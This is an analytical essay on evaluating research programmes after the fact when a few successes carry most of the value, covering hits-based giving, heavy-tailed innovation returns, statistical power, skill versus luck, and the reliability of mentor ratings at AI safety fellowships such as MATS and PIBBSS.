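# Judging research programmes after the fact when a few successes carry most of the value

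## What is being judged, and why research results are so uneven

Retrospective, or ex post, evaluation means judging a project, programme or funding decision after its results have begun to appear. Ex ante evaluation happens before the work starts. At the end of a grant round or fellowship, research funders need to know whether the money did any good and whether there should be another round.

A case from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, shows what information a funder has to judge by. In April 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) for a summer research fellowship. PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but keeps the old name for the fellowship. The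 fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors for about three months. Its purpose, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, was to find insights relevant to AI safety.

In its retrospective on the previous year's fellowship, PIBBSS reported that several early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety and that more senior fellows had produced more complete work. One mentor described a result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally). The funder has to use these career moves, papers and a mentor's opinion to work out whether anyone is safer. PIBBSS did not wait for the answer before scheduling its next round, a first winter cohort in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

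### Outputs, outcomes and impact

An output is what a project produces, such as a paper or a piece of software. An outcome is what changes because of the output, and impact is how much that change matters for the final goal. If a fellow writes a paper on detecting deception in AI models, the paper is an output. If a company reads it and changes how it monitors its systems, that change is an outcome, and any resulting fall in the risk of a serious accident is the impact. To judge whether the change happened because of the paper, we have to compare it with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. If the company was about to make the same change anyway, the paper made little difference.

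Belcher and Halliwell (2021), in *Conceptualizing the elements of research impact*, use "outcomes" for changes in what people do when research informs or influences them, and "realized benefits" for tangible changes in social, economic or physical conditions. They want to sort changes by kind, and consider the common definitions, which separate outcome from impact by how large, direct and lasting a change is, fundamentally flawed. Sorting by kind is useful for judging fellowships. A researcher's move into AI safety may be a large and permanent change, but it is still a change in what one person does rather than a reduction in risk.

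The verdict also depends on whether the evaluator is judging a project, a programme or the funder's decision to pay for a project. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) has separate entries for project evaluation and programme evaluation. Suppose a funder backs twenty projects, of which eighteen come to nothing and two turn out to matter a great deal. The eighteen projects failed, but the programme may still be a success if the other two were worth more than all twenty cost. The decision to back any one of the eighteen may also have been correct, given what the funder knew or could have found out at the time.

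### Hits-based giving

Some funders expect a few successes to produce most of the value, and plan for it. In hits-based giving, a funder backs projects that will probably fail, expecting the rare successes to make up for the failures. A hit is a project worth many times as much as a typical one in the same portfolio, and the portfolio is everything the funder backed in a given period, including the failures.

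Open Philanthropy set out the approach in 2016, and the current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, still illustrates it with two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so the second grant's is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. The two grants have the same expected value, and Coefficient Giving regards them as equally promising.

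An evaluator who looks at the risky grant a few years later will find, nine times in ten, that it produced nothing. One time in ten, it will have done ten times as much good as the safe grant. The funder made the same decision in every case, so calling it foolish after a failure and brilliant after a success is outcome bias, which means giving the result more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. The result is still some evidence, because real funders don't know the exact chance of success, and a failure weakly suggests that it was lower than they thought.

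In 2016 the organisation said it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It also predicted that outsiders would often find its choices overconfident and underinformed. This is candid, but it makes evaluation difficult, because a funder with good judgement and bad luck can have the same list of failures as a funder with bad judgement, and both can offer the same excuse. The current statement gives outsiders slightly more to judge it by. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and turns down projects where it cannot tell what success would look like. Its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

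Coefficient Giving's historical examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, and the March of Dimes' support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. These cases show that hits exist, but they are little evidence of how often bold bets pay off, because a list of famous successes leaves out the bets that nobody remembers. Coefficient Giving also names some disappointments of its own, including its grants for gene drives against malaria (genetic changes designed to spread through wild mosquitoes). Those grants have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives, and they could be either failed bets or bets that are still running.

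### How uneven the results are

Data that include ordinary cases as well as famous ones give better evidence of whether research value has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme values account for a large share of the total. By contrast, the tallest tenth of adults account for only slightly more than a tenth of all adults' combined height. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on the financial returns from inventions and innovations. Across these datasets, the top 10% of cases captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns.

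A companion paper, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, breaks the figures down.

| Data set | Cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US-origin patents filed in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities, yearly royalties | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
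| Startups, Venture Economics sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups, Horsley-Keogh sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s and 1980–84 | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

The last column, *a*, measures how quickly results become rarer as their value rises, among roughly the top quarter of each sample. It is the exponent in the Pareto formula *N* = *kV*^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of cases worth at least *V* and *k* is a constant. If *a* is 1, results ten times as large are ten times as rare; if *a* is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. When *a* is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of a real sample may not stabilise as the sample grows. The infinite average shouldn't be taken literally, because a less extreme curve, the lognormal, usually fits the full data better.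 Even so, Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a funder with a large number of projects still faces substantial variability that it cannot diversify away.

The two patent samples at the top of the table contain only survivors, patents whose owners had paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep them alive to full term. The unevenness is what remains after the obviously worthless ones have dropped out. Earlier estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, which *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* summarises, cover much broader groups of patents. There the top 10% held 47% of the value in Germany, 56% in the United Kingdom and 69% in France, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%. I would expect these shares to be on the low side for the top</br>

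## What a small number of results can show

Suppose a fellowship funds *n* projects, each with the same chance *p* of becoming a hit. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that none becomes a hit is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 projects with a 5% hit rate, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a 10% hit rate, it is still about 12%.

A cohort without a hit is weak evidence of a low hit rate. The result is about three times as likely with a 5% hit rate as with a 10% one. An evaluator who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 75% on the lower one, which leaves about a 25% chance that the programme has the higher rate and was unlucky. The same calculation works for other results.

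| Hits among 20 projects | Chance if the hit rate is 5% | Chance if it is 10% | How far the odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 to 1 towards 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 1.4 to 1 towards 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 29% | 1.5 to 1 towards 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% | 3.2 to 1 towards 10% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 13% | 8.4 to 1 towards 10% |

Only four or more hits would shift the odds by much more than three to one, and even the better programme gets that many in just 13% of cohorts. A funder that expects one hit in ten would need to see 29 failures in a row to reject that rate at the usual 5% level, and a funder that expects one in twenty would need to see 59.

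Comparing two programmes is harder, because both records are noisy. If one has a 5% hit rate and the other 10%, and each runs 20 projects, the better programme gets more hits about 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time, and the worse programme gets more hits the remaining 17% or so.

The standard formula for the number of projects each programme needs is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

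where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the programmes are really the same (two-sided significance), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (power). For rates of 5% and 10%, the answer is about 435 projects in each programme. At 20 projects a year, that would take nearly 22 years. Bigger differences are easier to detect, but telling 5% from 20% still takes about 76 projects each.

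All this assumes that the evaluator can tell hits from ordinary projects without error. If she recognises every real hit but also mistakes one ordinary project in twenty for a hit, many of the apparent hits will be false, because real hits are rare. The apparent hit rates become 9.75% and 14.5%, and the number of projects needed rises from 435 to about 740.

### When hits differ in size

Differences in the chance of success are not enough to explain how uneven research results are. Some successes must also be much more valuable than others, which a simple count ignores. Scherer and colleagues tested this with success rates that the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students had collected from 16 companies. On average, projects had a 57% chance of meeting their technical goals, then a 65% chance of reaching the market, then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return, which makes 27% overall.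 Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms, gave each its own three probabilities scattered around these averages, and multiplied them by the same potential profit. The top 10% of simulated firms took 23.8% of the profits, compared with 48% to 93% in the real data.

The Pareto distribution is a simple way to include this. If the least successful project is worth 1, the chance that a project is worth more than *x* is *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is the same tail exponent as before. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) explains that the true average is *a*/(*a* − 1), which is finite only when *a* is above 1. An *a* of 1.2 is close to the figure for new drugs in the 1970s and gives a less extreme tail than most of the innovation data. The true average is then 6, but the median project is worth only 1.8, and 88% of projects are worth less than the average.

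The top fraction *q* of projects holds a share *q*^(1 − 1/*a*) of all value. With *a* = 1.2, the best 1% of projects hold 46% of the value, and the best 0.1% hold 32%. A random cohort of 20 projects has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of containing none from the best 1%. Cohorts without one have an average value of about 3.2, roughly half the true average of 6. The true average is higher because a few cohorts contain an enormously valuable project. So an evaluator who treats one cohort's average as the true average will usually underestimate the programme, and will occasionally overestimate it by a lot.

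The same mechanism makes comparisons between programmes unreliable. If two identical programmes each have 20 projects, there is about a 30% chance that exactly one of them will have a project from the best 1%. A typical project in that group is worth about 83, which raises its programme's average to roughly 7, more than double the other's. An evaluator would be tempted to look for what the higher-scoring programme did right, even though the difference came from chance.

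Scherer and colleagues' stock market data provide a real example. They imagined setting aside $1,000 in January 1983 for each of 110 young technology companies, keeping it in the NASDAQ index until the company went public, and then moving it into the company's stock. By the end of 1995 these investments were worth $534,580, 6.5% more than the $501,908 from leaving everything in the index. Adobe accounted for $77,565 of the total. Without Adobe, the other 109 investments were worth about 8% less than the same money left in the index.

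The researchers' initial search had missed Microsoft. A $1,000 stake in Microsoft would have grown to $129,958, and including it raises the lead from 6.5% to about 31%. Whether these investments look mediocre or excellent depends on that one company. A research funder that loses touch with a few former grantees could make the same mistake without ever finding out.

An evaluator could try to correct the average for the big results that are probably missing. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does this for the death tolls of wars with more than 10,000 victims. It estimates the tail exponent first and derives the average from that, because estimates of the exponent are more stable. With an exponent of about 0.53, the average is finite only because a war can't kill more people than are alive. The estimated true average is three to four times the observed one, and 96% of the wars fall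 below it.

This works less well with a single cohort. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber put the error in an exponent estimated from 20 data points at about 25%. If the true exponent is 1.2, the estimate could range from 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5 the average project is worth 3, and at 0.9 the average is infinite. The correction also requires the evaluator to assume that the Pareto curve continues beyond the largest value in the sample, where there are no data to check it.

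### Whether a larger portfolio removes the risk

For most everyday quantities, such as people's height, halving the typical error in an estimated average takes four times as much data. If the value of projects follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, the error shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−1/6) for *n* projects, so halving it takes 64 times as many. A fellowship with 20 projects would need 1,280. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) measures how fat-tailed a distribution is by how much extra data steadies the observed average.

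With the lower exponents found in most of the innovation data, the average may not become stable even over thousands of projects, so Scherer and Harhoff don't expect pooling to remove the risk. They still recommend a large portfolio, because a funder often needs many projects to be reasonably confident of even one notable success. They also argue that evaluators should concentrate on the few big successes and not mark a technology programme down for having many economic failures.

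That advice is right about the failures, but it does little to stop a funder from fooling itself, because a bad programme would pass the test with one lucky success and a good programme would fail it until its first success.

Sornette and Zajdenweber reached a similar view about national research spending. They used film revenues as a stand-in for the returns to basic research because data on those returns were so poor. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million worldwide, almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place, and the exponent was around 1.5 across the years they studied. They argue that if research returns have a similar spread, any assessment over a period with only a few major discoveries will be highly unreliable. Film revenues are weak evidence about research, but the patent and startup data have still lower exponents, so the stand-in probably understates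 the problem.

### Telling skill from luck

A funder deciding whether to renew a programme wants to know if its good results will continue. That depends on how much of the variation between programmes comes from lasting differences in quality. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) quantifies this as the share of the variation in success that remains among people or projects of equal skill. The share ranges from 0, if success depends only on skill, to 1, if it depends only on luck.

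Suppose the figure for fellowships is 0.5, meaning that half of the variation comes from luck. If a fellowship scores 30 points above average this year, the best estimate for next year is 15 points above average, even if nothing about the fellowship changes. The programmes at the top of a ranking tend to be both good and lucky, and next year they will still be good but have only average luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

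It happens at the bottom of the ranking too. If a funder threatens to close its worst programme and the next cohort does better, the threat may not have caused the improvement. A funder that doubles the budget of its best programme and sees the results fall back may wrongly conclude that growth caused the decline.

Venture capital is a useful comparison for judging how much luck matters, because it also depends on rare successes and its results are measured in money. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) splits the variation in fund returns into lasting differences between firms, conditions that a firm's overlapping funds share, and everything else. For venture capital, the lasting differences account for 0.243 of a total variance of 6.933, or 3.5%. So if a new firm's first fund beats expectations by 20 percentage points a year, an investor should raise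 her estimate of the firm's long-run return by only about 0.7 points.

Firms do differ in skill, and one at the 75th percentile has an expected return 6.6 percentage points a year higher than one at the 25th, but it is hard to tell which firms are better. Among venture firms with five past funds, one with a top-quarter record has a 37% chance of having top-quarter expected returns, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that investors need to see 25 or more past funds to identify the best firms with reasonable certainty. Even 25 seems too few, since the chance is still only 53% after 50 funds, and no firm in their data has run anywhere near 50.

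A venture fund holds many investments, so it is more comparable to a cohort than to a single project. An annual fellowship would take 25 years to run 25 cohorts. Research programmes might be easier to tell apart than this suggests. Korteweg and Sørensen found smaller lasting differences in more developed and competitive markets, and AI safety fellowships are so young that nobody has had decades to weed out the weak ones, so the differences between them may be larger. There is no comparable dataset to test this on.

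Institutions that choose between private equity funds are in a position closer to that of a research funder. *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* compares their actual returns with the returns they would have had if the funds had been assigned to them at random. The actual returns vary more than the random ones, which suggests that some institutions are consistently better at choosing. The test covers many investors together, so it can detect skill in the group without showing whether a particular investor has it.

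In the cases discussed so far, better results have always been at least weak evidence of more skill. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can fail at the very top, where the best performers may be less skilled on average than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains the model. Performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, as when a popular song gets more airplay because it is popular. If merit varies little between people and the strength of this feedback varies a lot, the most extreme results come mostly from where the feedback is strongest, because a little early luck there can grow into a huge success.

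Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. This is regression to the mean again, but strong enough to reverse the order of the two groups.

In *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, Denrell argues that firms with moderately high performance, rather than the highest, have the highest expected skill. This does not apply to every research success, because the reversal needs strong feedback, and a proof or a working tool can be valuable however its author found it. The model gives reason for caution about inferring a person's ability from a spectacular result, especially in a fashionable area where attention attracts more attention. A funder should therefore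 count a lucky success in full when judging what its past money bought, but discount it when choosing whom to fund next.

*How much does performance differ between people?* makes a related distinction between the share of value that the top performers end up producing and the share that will come from the people a funder is most optimistic about in advance. The second share is the one that matters for selection. It can be far smaller, because a few people may produce most of the value without anyone being able to identify them beforehand.

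### Ways to get more from the record

One remedy is to pool cohorts. With five cohorts of 20 projects each, a programme with a 10% hit rate will get more hits than one with a 5% rate about 89% of the time, up from 61% with a single cohort. A conventional significance test on the same 100 projects per programme would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. But a funder with money for only one of the two programmes doesn't need a statistically significant difference to choose between them. If it has no other information and the costs are equal, it should back the one with the better record, which will usually be the one with the higher hit rate.

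Pooling projects helps less when their results are correlated. Fellows in one cohort may have the same mentors and work on the same fashionable problem, so that they succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two projects' results is *r*, then *n* projects give only as much information about the average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a cohort of 20 projects gives about as much information as ten independent ones.

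Consecutive cohorts can also share luck. In Korteweg and Sørensen's data, a private equity firm's successive funds overlapped by about six years on average, and the shared conditions explained 44% of the apparent link between one fund's performance and the next fund's. Three good fellowship cohorts during a boom in one research area are much weaker evidence than three good cohorts in different conditions.

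A longer record also helps to separate skill from luck. In the model in *The fair reward problem* (2019), skill's contribution to total success grows in proportion to time, while luck's grows with the square root of time. Over four years, skill therefore contributes four times as much as over one year, but luck only twice as much, so the ratio of skill to luck doubles. However, the early results may not represent the current programme if its staff, mentors and applicants have changed.

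The square-root rule also requires luck to be independent from one period to the next. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a 50% chance of being highly skilled, and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When each firm drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When each firm instead kept one draw for life, from a distribution with very long tails, the share rose at first and then fell back to about half. In this second case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because only firms with an extraordinary initial draw could survive that long.

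When one early success brings a researcher students, jobs and grants for decades, later achievements partly reflect the same piece of luck, and counting each one separately counts that luck many times. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, show that someone who succeeds after an initial failure can even have higher expected quality than someone who succeeds twice. This happens when a first success makes a second likely for everyone, so the second reveals little about quality. An evaluator should therefore ask what advantages each new result started with before adding it to the record.

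Following the same projects for longer, rather than collecting new ones, gives a better estimate of what each is worth, but it can also make the values more uneven. Among the technology companies that Scherer and colleagues tracked, the exponent for the top quarter fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 at the end of 1995, which means the average came to depend on fewer companies.

Evaluators can also measure something more common than hits. Suppose reviewers would rate 30% of one programme's projects as promising and 50% of another's. By the formula above, detecting that difference takes about 93 projects in each programme, compared with 435 to detect a difference between hit rates of 5% and 10%. The smaller sample is only useful if promising projects become hits more often than the rest. Checking this requires many hits, which a single fellowship doesn't have, so the evidence has to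 come from larger bodies of research.

Intermediate indicators are steadier partly because they understate the extremes. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* finds tail exponents of roughly 3 to 5 for patent citations, against 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 4, the best 1% of cases hold about 3% of the total, compared with 46% when the exponent is 1.2. The average of such an indicator settles quickly as results accumulate, but a project worth a thousand ordinary ones may score only a few times higher than an ordinary project.

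## Ratings by mentors and outside experts

A rating is usually the first evidence a programme gets about its research, because a mentor can give one before anyone has published or cited the work. Like other intermediate indicators, a rating understates the extremes, and depends heavily on who gives it.

### How a mentor rating is made

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is an AI safety research fellowship that had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023. Mentors rated each fellow's depth of skill, breadth of knowledge and research taste, and then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they supported the research continuing. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant the mentor was undecided, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. The average support rating was 8.1.

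This rating is partly a forecast, since it concerns whether more work on the project would be worthwhile. Most fellows had not yet written a paper, which MATS expected them to do in a later extension phase.

MATS warned that mentors have their own standards and priorities, and that some had not answered the survey. One MATS mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to people who were exciting to work with, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might give the same people 9s. Averaging doesn't remove these differences when there are only 15 mentors with about four fellows each. If a third of the variation in scores comes from how generous each mentor is, 60 ratings give no more information about the average than 30 independent ones.

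PIBBSS had even fewer ratings in 2024. It reported that 6 of 8 mentors rated the outcomes 7 or above, and that 8 of 9 were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. With eight answers, one different rating could move the first figure by 12.5 percentage points.

The PIBBSS mentor's description of "a 70th percentile paper" was more useful to the funder than a score, because it ranks the paper against others. But if the value of papers follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, a paper at the 70th percentile is worth 2.7 times as much as the least valuable one, and the average is 6 times as much, so the paper would be better than most of the field but worth less than half the average.

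### Averages and the few best projects

When MATS published its 2023 results, one reader suggested that the top one to three research outputs and the top one to five fellows probably accounted for most of the impact. The reader asked MATS to name them, and argued that a donor would care more about whether the research was good than about an average survey rating. MATS replied that this was plausible and it wanted to investigate, but that it was hard to judge a fellow's research and career until 3 to 12 months after the programme.

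Another reader questioned MATS's headline figure that 94% of fellows had received a 7 or higher. Raters tend to avoid low marks, so a 7 or 8 may be lukewarm, and the figure might mean only that 6% of fellows had failed, not that the rest had succeeded. MATS answered that mentors had given 18% of projects a 10 and 28% a 9, which the reader thought was a good result.

It is a good result, but it doesn't answer the first reader. If mentors rated all 60 fellows, the 18% with the top mark are about 11 people. The one to five fellows who matter most may be among them, but nobody can tell which from the scores. They may also have missed the top mark because their mentors were strict or did not see the point of the work.

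The average rating can put two cohorts in the wrong order. Suppose mentors give every project in one cohort an 8. In another cohort of 20, they give 19 projects a 7 and one a 10, for an average of 7.15. If the project rated 10 is worth a hundred ordinary ones, the second cohort did far more good. An evaluator could instead ask each mentor how many typical projects they would give up to keep the one being rated. The answers would be noisy, but they would have no upper limit.

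### What the four MATS scores measure

MATS later switched to scoring fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The most detailed evidence on these scores is MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026 that was meant to help redesign how fellows are selected. One part, *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, uses principal component analysis to work out how many separate things the mentors are measuring.

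The method puts the four scores on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from fellow to fellow, which is called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the four components together account for all the variation. Each component would account for about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated, while the first would account for all of it if the scores always rose and fell together.

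| Cohort | Fellows | First component | Second component | Implied average correlation between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 0.49 |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 0.47 |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 0.55 |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 0.59 |

The first component weights all four scores nearly equally, so it is close to a simple average. With equal weights, its share of the variation is (1 + 3*r*)/4, where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of scores. The last column of the table comes from solving this for *r*.

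MATS attributes the pattern to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects the scores for individual qualities. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow may give a high mark for AI safety knowledge without having seen much evidence of it. However, the same pattern would appear if able researchers tended to be good at all four qualities, and principal component analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. MATS could do so by having different people score different qualities, or by comparing the mentors' marks for AI safety knowledge with scores on a written test.

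The halo probably doesn't explain all the variation in the ratings, because the second component accounts for more than a fifth of it in every cohort. In its written summary, MATS puts that share at roughly 10% to 15% and advises against reading much into the component, but the table in the same analysis gives 21% to 23%.

Applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, also suggest that mentors notice differences between the qualities they rate. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the correlation between coding scores and ratings of mission alignment was −0.29 in cohort 7.0 and −0.33 in cohort 8.0, while the correlation with ratings of research execution was only −0.09 and −0.08. If mentors had rated all four qualities from one overall impression, these correlations should have been about the same. The gap was much smaller in cohort 9.0.

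Coding scores predict who gets into MATS but not how mentors later rate those admitted, which is the "paradox" in the title. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, the correlation between coding scores and the average mentor rating was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

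That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Applicants with poor coding scores got in only if they were strong in some other way, which lowers the correlation among fellows even if the test is informative about applicants in general. MATS can't check this because it has no mentor ratings for the people it rejected. A funder faces the same problem when it tries to learn from its grants which application criteria matter.

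Other information in the applications doesn't predict the ratings well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that education, coding scores and reviewers' marks together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. MATS attributes the rest to things like the project and the fit between fellow and mentor, but some of it must be noise in the ratings. Some fellows had more than one rating, and MATS averaged these before its analyses. Comparing these ratings would show how often two mentors agree about the same person.

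### Whether the ratings track good research

MATS also has fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. In summer 2023 the plan had to describe a risk from AI, how the research might reduce it, and a project to carry out that research. If mentors and plan reviewers were both good at spotting promising research, their marks should agree to some extent.

In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, plan grades correlate only weakly with mentor ratings, at 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The correlation between plan grades and whether the fellow later published anything is between −0.03 and 0.08. MATS describes the agreement with mentors as decreasing, but with 72 fellows in cohort 7.0 and 86 in 9.0, a drop from 0.23 to 0.06 could easily be chance.

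MATS offers three explanations. The newer plan grades may measure something mentors don't value, such as how much the work would reduce AI risk. The samples may be too small to show anything but noise. Or both marks may measure real but different aspects of quality. Low grades may also reflect a lack of effort on the plan. In 2023 some fellows neglected their plans because they already had funding or did not want to stay for the extension, and some mentors told them to work on the research instead.

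MATS concludes that mentor ratings are the cleaner measure. The data don't establish this, because a weak correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is noisier. Finding that highly rated fellows go on to do better wouldn't establish it either, because a mentor's good opinion can help bring about the success it seems to predict. In 2023, for example, MATS relied partly on mentors' endorsements when it gave 25 of 33 applicants a place in the four-month extension.

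The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and the share of fellows counted as high quality stayed at around 25% to 35%. (The coding-test analysis gives slightly lower averages, 6.98 to 7.10, for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0.) MATS takes this stability to mean that the pool of applicants limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may judge each fellow against the ones they have seen recently. If so, the average would stay near 7 even if the programme's fellows got better or worse over several years.

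In a public argument before the winter 2026 programme, a critic claimed that the quality of the median participant had fallen for several cohorts in a row. The critic also said that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk when they finished. A MATS representative called that incorrect and said measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently risen. The May 2026 analysis supports neither a rise nor a fall in the ratings, at least from cohort 6.0 onwards.

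The critic guessed that any rise in the ratings came from recruiting more mentors who mainly want machine learning skill. The MATS representative largely agreed, saying that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, and saw this as a good thing. The representative added that even the technical mentors the critic rates highly mostly seem to care about research ability and to think that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic replied that researchers who do good work don't necessarily know what is most important for the field.

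A mentor in the discussion found most projects at a recent MATS poster session fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, saying that fellows' careers benefit most from a project that others can easily understand and assess, even when the mentor would rather they spent three months thinking.

The critic has the stronger argument about what the ratings can show. Mission alignment and AI safety knowledge make up about half of the average score, so it measures more than execution, but the mentors also decide what counts as knowledge and alignment. A mentor can say whether a fellow did well at the work the mentor wanted done. That doesn't show whether the work was worth doing, which matters more to a funder trying to reduce risk.

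### Why mentors know more and outsiders may be fairer

The reason to ask mentors is that nobody else has seen as much of the work. A mentor may have read the drafts, watched experiments fail and learned which ideas were the fellow's own. Much of this never appears in a paper, especially when a project fails for an instructive reason. Mentors also understand the problem well enough to tell a hard result from an easy one. But they vary in how closely they follow a project. About half of the MATS fellows in 2023 said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project.

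The argument against mentor ratings is that mentors are partly marking their own work. About a quarter of those fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter had an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. A mentor who suggested a project presumably thought it was a good idea. If the mentor's whole approach is a dead end, a fellow who executes it perfectly can still get a 10.

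Mentors also benefit from the programme. Progress on their own projects was among the benefits that MATS mentors in the following cohort named most often. For winter 2024–25, MATS used ratings from past fellows, among other things, to decide how many new fellows each returning mentor would get. This is a sensible way to find good mentors, but it gives mentors a mild reason to rate their fellows kindly.

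Outside experts have less at stake, but they often disagree with each other. *Expert Failure* (Eisen, MacCallum and Neylon, 2013) draws attention to a study by Adam Eyre-Walker and Nina Stoletzki of expert opinion on more than 6,000 published papers. Two experts had independently given a score from 1 to 4 to each of the 716 papers that came from research funded at least partly by the Wellcome Trust. The rest came from F1000, a service in which experts recommend papers in biology and medicine.

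The two Wellcome experts gave the same score 47% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. The correlation between their scores was 0.36, and between pairs of F1000 experts it was 0.26. If each score is the paper's merit plus an independent error, the correlation *r* between two experts is the variance of merit divided by the total variance. The variance of the errors is then (1 − *r*)/*r* times the variance of merit, which is 1.8 times for the Wellcome papers and 2.9 times for the F1000 papers.

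The experts' scores correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (roughly, how often other researchers cite its recent papers) than with each other. The correlation with impact factor was 0.48 for the Wellcome papers and 0.35 for F1000. When Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki removed the influence of the impact factor, the correlation between experts fell to 0.15 and 0.17, and the errors became about five times as large as the differences in merit. This ratio is an upper estimate, because some of the agreement they removed would be real if prestigious journals publish better papers. Even by the lower estimate, without this adjustment, one expert's score is mostly error.

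F1000's *Isn't all expert peer review subjective?* objects that the same is true of the peer review that journals and funders rely on, and that citations are a flawed measure of impact. Both points are fair, but the first doesn't make expert ratings any more reliable, and the low agreement between experts doesn't depend on citations.

For a funder looking for hits, agreement about the very best papers matters more than overall agreement, and the Wellcome data are more encouraging on this point. The two experts each gave the top score 15 times. They agreed on a top score for six papers, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. In 14 of the 18 cases where only one expert gave the top score, the other gave the second-highest. Six papers is a small number, and some of the agreement could reflect shared respect for famous journals, but it clearly wasn't all chance.

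Experts can also miss all of the top papers. Wardle studied F1000 recommendations in ecology and found that the service's experts had recommended none of the 12 most cited papers from 2005.

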